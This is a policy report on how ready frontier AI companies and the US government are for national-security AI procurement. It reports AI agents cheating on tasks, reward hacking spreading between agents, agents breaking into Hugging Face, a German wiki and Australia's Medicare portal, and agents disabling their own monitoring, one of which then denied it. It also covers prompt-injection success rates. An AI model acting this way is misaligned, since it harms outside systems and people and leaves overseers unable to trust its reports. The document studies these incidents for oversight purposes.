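| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company's name is only a rough guide to how its models score, since Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences between scores mean little because each score is an estimate. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Astra and Grok, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

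Claude, which the Pentagon excluded as a security risk, cheated on this test about half as often as Gemini 4 Neon and less than a tenth as often as Grok 4.7, two of its three main replacements. This doesn't refute Michael, who feared deliberate sabotage, but a buyer worried about what a model might do on a classified network should also worry about ordinary cheating.

Models rank differently on other tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly, with an attack success rate of 94.3%, which probably means that at least one of 15 attempts usually worked. It is not public whether the Pentagon uses that version of Nemotron.

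Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a conflict of interest, though it has a written policy on this. Gray Swan's figures are more useful to a buyer than a developer's own figures, but an agency should repeat the test before relying on them for a contract.

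### From the public model to the government's copy

The version on a government network may be older than the one in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, two and a half months after ChatGPT Mil opened, and the Pentagon has not published which versions its staff use. A government version may also have different training, instructions and monitors. Any of these differences could make it cheat more or less often, so Astra's rate of 0.8% and Grok's rate of 50.9% may not apply to ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

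The kind of work being tested matters as much. Claude Opus 5.5 had a low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tasks, but Andon Labs found that it invented price histories to get better deals from suppliers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks and caught all of them breaking the rules, as described in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers later asked the models about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI model it used to look for cheating may have missed some. An agency buying a model for cyber operations should give these results more weight than a test on office chores.

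Telling an agent not to cheat may not stop it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

Agents may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were then given a new task with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

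These experiments made cheating tempting by telling agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, so the percentages won't transfer to a headquarters, but the lesson for testing probably still applies. Pentagon staff have already built tens of thousands of agents, and if those agents share files, testing each one alone could miss how they behave together. It would also be sensible to remove cheating work that has been rejected from the shared record so that other agents can't copy it.

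### Making a passed review a condition of sale

The government could refuse to buy any frontier model that has not passed a safety review. Pistillo and Stix propose this for production contracts, and the same rule could apply to orders from the GSA catalogue or to models inside Palantir's software. The rule would give CAISI's findings a consequence they currently lack. The June order does not authorise a compulsory licence, but this rule would not be one, because a company whose model failed the review could still sell it to everyone else.

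The main objection to reviewing each model is delay. If a supplier releases a better model every month and each one waits 30 days for review, government staff will always be about one model behind. With a 90-day review, they will be about three behind. This lag could matter a great deal in cyber defence, though it hardly matters for filling in travel forms.

Much of this delay is avoidable. ChatGPT Mil took 203 days to go from announcement to general use, so a 30-day review done alongside the other work need not have delayed it. Under the June order, the government can also start testing a model before its release, and if the review finishes by then, it doesn't make the government wait longer than other customers. Delays to updates are harder to avoid, because a model that is already installed needs much less preparation and the review could account for most of the wait. A shorter set of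 tests focused on what has changed would help.

Another objection is that officials could use the review to punish a company they dislike, which suppliers have reason to worry about after the dispute with Anthropic. The best protection is to set the pass marks in advance, apply them to every supplier and let an outside evaluator repeat any test that a company fails. Basumallik and colleagues also want Congress to press the Pentagon to treat developers uniformly and transparently. One drawback of pass marks is that companies will train their models to meet them, so the testers would have to keep changing the questions.

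The government may also have less bargaining power than its size suggests. A $200 million contract ceiling is a tiny part of a leading company's revenue, and a company that found the review too slow could stop offering its best model. But the five companies with CAISI agreements already submit models for testing without being paid, so a review based on the same tests would add little to their work.

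An agency could restrict a model that fails a review instead of banning it completely. If a model cheated in half its runs as an agent, the agency could still let staff use it in a chat window, where a person reads each answer before acting on it. The agency should not let the model delete files or send messages unattended until a later version passes. In an emergency, a commander could get a short-term waiver, provided that the Pentagon told Congress and kept a record of what the model did.

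## How ready the companies are

A test covers one version of one model. A government that builds its work around a supplier also depends on that supplier to protect the model's weights from theft, control its own experiments, report what goes wrong and remain able to deliver. Many rules for ordinary defence contractors don't fit frontier AI companies well.

### Keeping spies out

Anyone who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model without having to train it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that China's Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models. It thinks that protecting weights against theft by a state could take years, partly because companies have to guard them while many strangers use the models.

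Companies have a commercial reason to protect model weights that are very expensive to develop. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubt that this incentive is enough. A company racing its rivals may see security as an expense that slows it down, especially if it suspects they are cutting corners. Even the companies that publish security plans follow different standards.

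Mitch and colleagues studied how seven American compliance regimes (their table lists eight) get private firms to protect things like nuclear plants, chemicals and medical records. Each regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these is weak, more firms leave gaps in their security. The researchers then sketched four approaches for AI developers and rated how much security each would achieve.

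| Approach | Developers covered | Checks | Penalties | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards under a new law | All with high-risk models | Inspections, audits, government break-in tests | Fines, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want federal customers | Outside audits, regular scans for weaknesses | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | Outside audits, regular scans for weaknesses | Loss of certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low |
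| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | No common checks | None | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement. Authorisation for federal use looks the most practical option for defence purchases, because it would extend FedRAMP from the cloud service to the model's developer, and officials could introduce it through purchasing rules. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could deter developers from federal work. That danger is real because a Pentagon contract is worth so little to a leading AI company.

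The Pentagon already imposes security rules on its contractors. Those that do classified work need a facility clearance. A standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect sensitive unclassified defence information and report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The CMMC certification programme checks their security. Under the False Claims Act, a company that lies about complying can owe three times the government's losses. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady run of settlements over contractors' cybersecurity in 2025.

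These rules mainly protect the government's information. They don't normally cover a commercial model's weights, even if the military version is almost the same model. The Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI companies are exempt from many standard clauses, so the 72-hour rule applies only if the two sides write it into the agreement.

The security framework that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act should narrow this gap. It has to cover theft of AI systems, tampering, poisoned data and incident reporting, and the Pentagon must add it to existing programmes such as CMMC. Freshfields expects it to apply to "non-traditional" contractors too.

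### An arrest and an intrusion

On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

The accusation is unproven. A hidden microphone could record executives discussing customers, security weaknesses and unreleased models, all of which would interest a foreign intelligence service, though it would be a poor way to steal model weights. Facility clearances only partly address this threat, because most people who walk past a conference room at an AI company need no personal vetting.

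Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026).

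The two accounts disagree more about how serious the intrusion was than about whether it happened. In Anthropic's favour, the agents apparently did not get from the business systems to the weights, which should matter most to a buyer. But a hostile intelligence service could use internal messages to work out which employees have access to the weights and how to trick them, and unlike Cathedral, it would not make the intrusion public.

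### OpenAI's runaway agents

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The best known happened during a test of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype got into Hugging Face, which AI researchers use to share their work, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency. People familiar with the investigation said the intrusion lasted days, and that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

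OpenAI did not disclose every case voluntarily. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it first. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents may have been trying too hard to finish their tasks, which it called "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

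It is hard to judge a company by the number of cases it publishes, because a company that doesn't look for them will have none to report. OpenAI searched an enormous number of old runs for trouble, and its newest models cheated less than any rival's in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI's delays in noticing problems are more worrying than the number of cases, because it may be responsible for some of the monitoring on a classified network. It was slow to notice agents attacking another company from OpenAI's own systems.

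Anthropic has had similar trouble. It told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, and that he pointed to costly safety steps it had taken, such as delaying Mythos and filtering out help with biological weapons.

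Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies say they have since the incidents slowed some of their training to improve safety.

### The Australian Medicare breach

The case that most damaged OpenAI's standing with a government involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the case in order through emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. All dates are in Australian time.

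- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards usual in public models, is researching medical spending. It tries to get non-public data from a national health institute and fails. It then breaks into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
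- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff find the email on a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has a flaw.
- **19 September:** Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.
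- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public.

OpenAI said in its email that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or left itself a way to regain access. It offered to brief the agency and hand over its evidence.

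Albanese said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but warned that other government systems might also be affected (The Queenslander, *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) puts the number of those systems at three.

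Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward and told Sam Altman he was disappointed, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. OpenAI emailed its warning 83 days after the breach, to an inbox that the agency checked once a day. It may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but it knew for the last 29. The inbox is a normal place for a stranger to report a flaw, but a company whose own software has exploited the flaw should phone the agency.

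The Australian government was slow too. Its officials took five days to confirm the flaw and nine to tell the prime minister's office. The messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

American defence contractors have 72 hours to report intrusions into their own systems. If OpenAI had met the same deadline, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August. The American clause would not have required that report, because its drafters did not anticipate a contractor's product breaking into a friendly government's computers during testing. Contracts for AI agents need a rule for that case, including a named official to call.

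### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes more than most companies about whether its models might act against people. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), it argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment. (A misaligned model is one whose aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended.) The report rates the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The *Risk Report* also discloses that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier.

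On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe from its models as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

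METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report and done without the wider access that METR now has. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but asked only for small changes that did not affect the conclusions, which counts in its favour.

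METR's main reason is uncomfortable for a buyer because governments want more capable models, and each improvement removes some of the reassurance that came from the last model's limits. If safeguards don't improve at least as fast, the same review a year later could reach a different answer. METR found a hint of this in another part of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

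Part of the trouble is a lack of established methods. Cotra argues that nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. METR's reviewers had to decide what would count as evidence as they went along.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Both companies now give outside organisations internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

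| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |

METR's team has Anthropic laptops and desks, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can redact material such as customers' data, legal advice and details of its model design. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more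 limited rights to publish.

On paper, METR's terms at Anthropic are better than those OpenAI offers, because "confidential" could describe nearly everything at an AI company. More organisations examine OpenAI, which helps if one misses something.

For METR's next big publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, not just material in its narrow categories. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had and hadn't been able to discuss.

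Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since giving its methods to every competitor would make things worse if AI is advancing dangerously fast. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations. Unlike the public, a government buyer could ask to see the unredacted evidence before signing a contract, because it can keep secrets.

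Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He wrote in September, before the terms were public, and the promise not to veto addresses part of his objection. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

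His point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside big banks, but those examiners work for a government that can fine a bank or close it, while METR can only write a report. Weapons makers have something closer to bank examiners, because the Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency keeps its own staff at major plants. METR's team at Anthropic also can't see how soldiers use Claude on a classified network, since Anthropic can't see that either.

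### Money and delays

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The securities filing that reported these losses also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

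The operating loss is small, about 3% of the quarter's $17 billion revenue. The commitments are harder to dismiss:

- $17 billion × 4 = $68 billion a year
- $895 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 13 years of revenue

Anthropic doesn't have to pay all of this at once, and its revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If it keeps growing quickly, it can meet the commitments. But growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and because Anthropic has promised to buy this much computing, it can't easily cut spending if customers leave.

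Federal law requires an ordinary contractor to have enough money to perform the contract, or be able to get it. Any of the leading AI companies would easily pass that test for a $200 million prototype. Passing it is weak evidence that the company will still be making frontier models in five years. If a supplier went bankrupt, its model would keep running on a classified network, much as Claude did during the ban, but the government would get no new versions and might have nobody to ask for help when the model went wrong.

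A supplier can also choose to slow down. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next big model by at least six weeks, until January, so it could work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

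A six-week delay is short by defence standards, though a military planner may still dislike depending on a company that can do this. Weapons programmes slip by years, and the Pentagon took far longer than six weeks to open ChatGPT Mil. A defence customer should also want a supplier to fix its security before training a more dangerous model.

Critics worry instead that the delay is too small to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year.

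### Staff who object or leave

Staff protests have already led one Pentagon supplier, Google, to leave Project Maven. Some of the staff who objected in 2026 were worried about more than military work. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

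David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). Buyers rely on such reports to learn what a model can do, so his loss of confidence in the company matters.

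Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged more staff to leave on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many did, governments would be buying from companies with fewer people inclined to raise an alarm. Some senior staff have stayed and still speak more bluntly than an arms maker's chief engineer probably could without losing the job. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

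The law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking, gross waste or a serious danger to the public connected with a contract. AI companies' staff have argued that protection for reporting illegal conduct doesn't help them much, because no law yet covers many of the dangers they see. CSET proposes a secure reporting line to a government body such as CAISI, legal protection from retaliation, and possibly compensation for career damage. The line would be most useful for classified work, where employees can't discuss their doubts about a model with journalists, or even with most colleagues.

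## How ready the United States government is

A well-prepared government can make up for some of its suppliers' weaknesses by repeating their tests, keeping a second model ready and catching mistakes that the suppliers cannot see. In early 2025, the common worry was that the US government used too little AI to learn how to do this. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), from the research group Forethought, reported that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Pentagon alone accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts.

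Adoption has since sped up, though Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a few large agencies still account for most of it. Agencies have been slower to prepare. To be ready, an agency needs people who can judge a model, secure computers to run it on, money it can spend in time, clear legal authority and a plan for when the model fails.

### Staff who can judge a model

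GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers five agencies, including the Pentagon. Officials at all five said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made AI harder to buy. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to speed up benefits decisions struggled even to write the criteria for choosing a supplier, and a team in that position will find it hard to judge suppliers' claims about their models.

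GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Defense Department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that need AI skills. The department planned to label those jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish related work by March 2027, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no update. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the department shed about 10% of its civilian staff in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness. Without a full list of its AI specialists, the department would struggle to say how many of them left.

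Some of the cuts fell on the office that oversees realistic testing of weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant functions and reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that this streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws. AI models are not the office's main subject, but the Pentagon will need more of its kind of expertise as it builds them into weapons and targeting software.

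Pay makes it hard to replace the people who left. In Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an agenda from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, the figures for 2025 are:

- **Highest ordinary federal salary:** $195,200
- **Highest total with bonuses:** $250,600
- **Median software engineer at leading AI companies:** more than $500,000

An engineer earning that median would lose about half their pay by joining the government, even with the largest bonuses. Ethics rules may also require new officials to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could matter more than the pay cut to an early employee of a successful AI company.

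The US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 to place 1,000 technologists in agencies, still drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But its fellows serve for only one or two years, so many will leave soon after learning how an agency works.

### Classified computing

In May 2026 the CIA, the NSA and other agencies lacked the chips to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chip, which needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a *New York Times* story based on current and former officials. Congress still had to agree, and it is unclear whether it has. In the meantime the administration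 was moving $800 million from other purposes.

Money cannot fix the shortage quickly. Classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security, so a cloud company cannot simply set aside part of a commercial data centre for the government. An agency could do some of the work on unclassified systems, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

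The shortage also affected the government's choice of supplier. Anthropic's Mythos runs better on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, therefore authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban. Emil Michael defended the exception by pointing to Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, but the NSA also could not have run some of the alternatives on the chips it had.

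Cloud companies have begun to offer intelligence agencies more support. In June, Amazon Web Services announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for the agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos would run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence. The CoreWeave and Leidos plan is more useful against a chip shortage, because credits make computing cheaper without adding any. Credits may also tie the agencies more closely to Amazon, which already hosts most of their classified AI models.

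### Money that arrives in time

Congress gives the Pentagon separate budgets for research, procurement and maintenance, a system officials call the "color of money". An aircraft passes through those stages more or less in order. A supplier of AI software improves, sells and maintains its product all at once, so it can be hard to tell which budget should pay for it. Mahmood writes that such purchases routinely stall for months and some never go ahead. Since 2019, a pilot scheme has let the Pentagon pay for all three activities from a single budget for some software, and he wants Congress to allow the same for AI. Congress probably should, provided the Pentagon reports what it bought, because the separate budgets also help Congress check that money was spent as it voted.

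Contracting is also slow. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. In their view, what an agency buys at that pace is no longer innovative.

Faster ways of buying can leave the buyer with less control. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters, but a new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines, so it used an existing one. Under that contract, it could not require the supplier to test the product after the award. An intelligence agency that used an existing contract to get a model onto its network quickly might discover that it had no right to require such testing only when the model began to make mistakes.

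Some national security plans also depend on money that Congress has not provided. NSPM-11 assigns part of the development of military and intelligence uses to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for applying AI to science. A year after the programme began, its director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more funding (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

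### Legal authority

The government has not settled on one rule for what suppliers may forbid. While the Pentagon was insisting that suppliers allow "any lawful use", the White House was finalising a classified contract that would let the NSA, part of the Pentagon, keep using Anthropic's models. According to officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the contract omitted that term and included a provision to keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted it to be a template for deals with other companies.

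The officials said the agencies gave up little because the law already restricts what the NSA and CIA may collect about Americans. That is reasonable, but it weakens the Pentagon's claim that a supplier's limit on surveillance is intolerable in principle. It is not public whether the two sides signed the NSA contract, or how officials would reconcile it with NSPM-11, which was issued two weeks after the story appeared and orders the government to drop suppliers that repeatedly go against the memorandum's policies.

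All five agencies in GAO's review also said that securing rights to their own data was a challenge. Legal, programme and contracting staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, held a two-day meeting on data rights, and officials said afterwards that they still needed training on the contract clauses. If the government does not own the data and outputs it has built up with one supplier, it may be unable to give them to the next.

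### Plans for failure

A model can also fail because the government gives it bad data. Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform, gathers information from 437 systems to help leaders make decisions. In May 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published an audit of the controls on data from the non-financial systems. MeriTalk reports that it found:

- no data-sharing agreement with 78 of 387 source systems, or about 20%;
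- faulty or incomplete access requests for 26 of the 29 users with special privileges;
- no effective process for monitoring who used the platform;
- no alerts to a system's owners when a data transfer went wrong.

The audit found "limited assurance" that the data was accurate and complete. A language model given such data could produce a fluent summary of figures that were already wrong.

Advana belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which also buys the Pentagon's frontier models. Its officials blamed high turnover and staff shortages, and said they had not thought the security standard applied to every source system. The office rejected 10 of the audit's 12 recommendations. It plans to use data-sharing agreements only for unusual cases. Going without them for routine feeds may be sensible, but the change will take two years.

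The office was already overdue on some of its work in November 2024, according to an evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on whether the department had acted on this evaluation and four other reviews, including a classified one of Maven from February 2026. Across all subjects, the Pentagon had carried out 17 of 79 priority recommendations about a year after GAO listed them, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

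Agencies also lack a good way to learn from each other's failures. The General Services Administration has developed a shared online library for lessons about buying AI, but GAO found that four agencies, including the Pentagon and GSA itself, were not systematically collecting lessons to put in it. All four agreed to change their policies.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from breakdowns and attacks. The public text never uses the phrase again, so it does not explicitly order any agency to plan such a response, though the classified annex may.

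### NSPM-11's pillars and deadlines

The White House issued the memorandum partly because it thought security agencies were adopting AI too slowly, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The policy has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".
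- **Adaptation:** They should fit commercial or open-source AI to their own needs, and build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- **Assurance:** Systems must work reliably, cope with unexpected conditions, follow the objectives set for them and allow correction. No supplier or enemy may be able to switch them off.
- **Accountability:** Commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use and for civil liberties at every level.

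Most of the detailed orders had a deadline of 90 or 120 days.

| Due | Task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary |
| 3 September 2026 | Set a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget director |
| 3 September 2026 | Plan secure computing, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director |
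| 3 October 2026 | Change procurement so that agencies can quickly add new models from several suppliers | Defence secretary and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October 2026 | Form partnerships to help AI companies protect their models | Defence and energy secretaries, intelligence director and NSA |
| 3 October 2026 | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
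| 3 October 2026 | Create and begin an AI training course | Intelligence director and defence secretary |
| 3 October 2026 | Submit standard testing methods for review | Defence secretary, through the NSA, and intelligence director |

All these dates have passed. The new weapons directive had not appeared publicly by early December, and it is unclear which of the other tasks the agencies completed. Some of the results would be classified or internal, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence of a missed deadline. Agencies could formally complete a few of the tasks with little real progress. The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts" to create the expert reserve, which a first planning meeting might satisfy. The test range depends on money from Congress.

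In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a task force under him has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around early February 2027. Clayton's office shares responsibility for many of the memorandum's tasks, so he may be well placed to find out which are unfinished, but the same responsibility makes him an awkward choice to judge whether agencies are adopting AI too quickly.

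### What two think tanks would change

Analysts disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from governing AI cautiously to adopting it fast. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" from President Biden's policy. Horowitz is right that the principle that humans stay responsible continues, but the threat to cancel suppliers' contracts is a much bigger departure from Biden's policy.

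In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, assess NSPM-11 for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen says the government depends on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. He thinks it can gain leverage by offering contracts and security help, testing models itself and keeping several suppliers. But he notes that the memorandum doesn't settle who decides which uses are lawful: the company, the executive, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to decide, and to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to follow its own rules, however good they are.

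Mahmood, writing two months before the memorandum, worries mainly that hiring rules, procurement rules and a lack of secure computing will keep the government behind. He asks Congress to:

- contribute $50 million to the Tech Force, enough to pay about a third of each fellow's salary;
- give the Pentagon $100 million to try out a reserve of technologists who could serve up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs;
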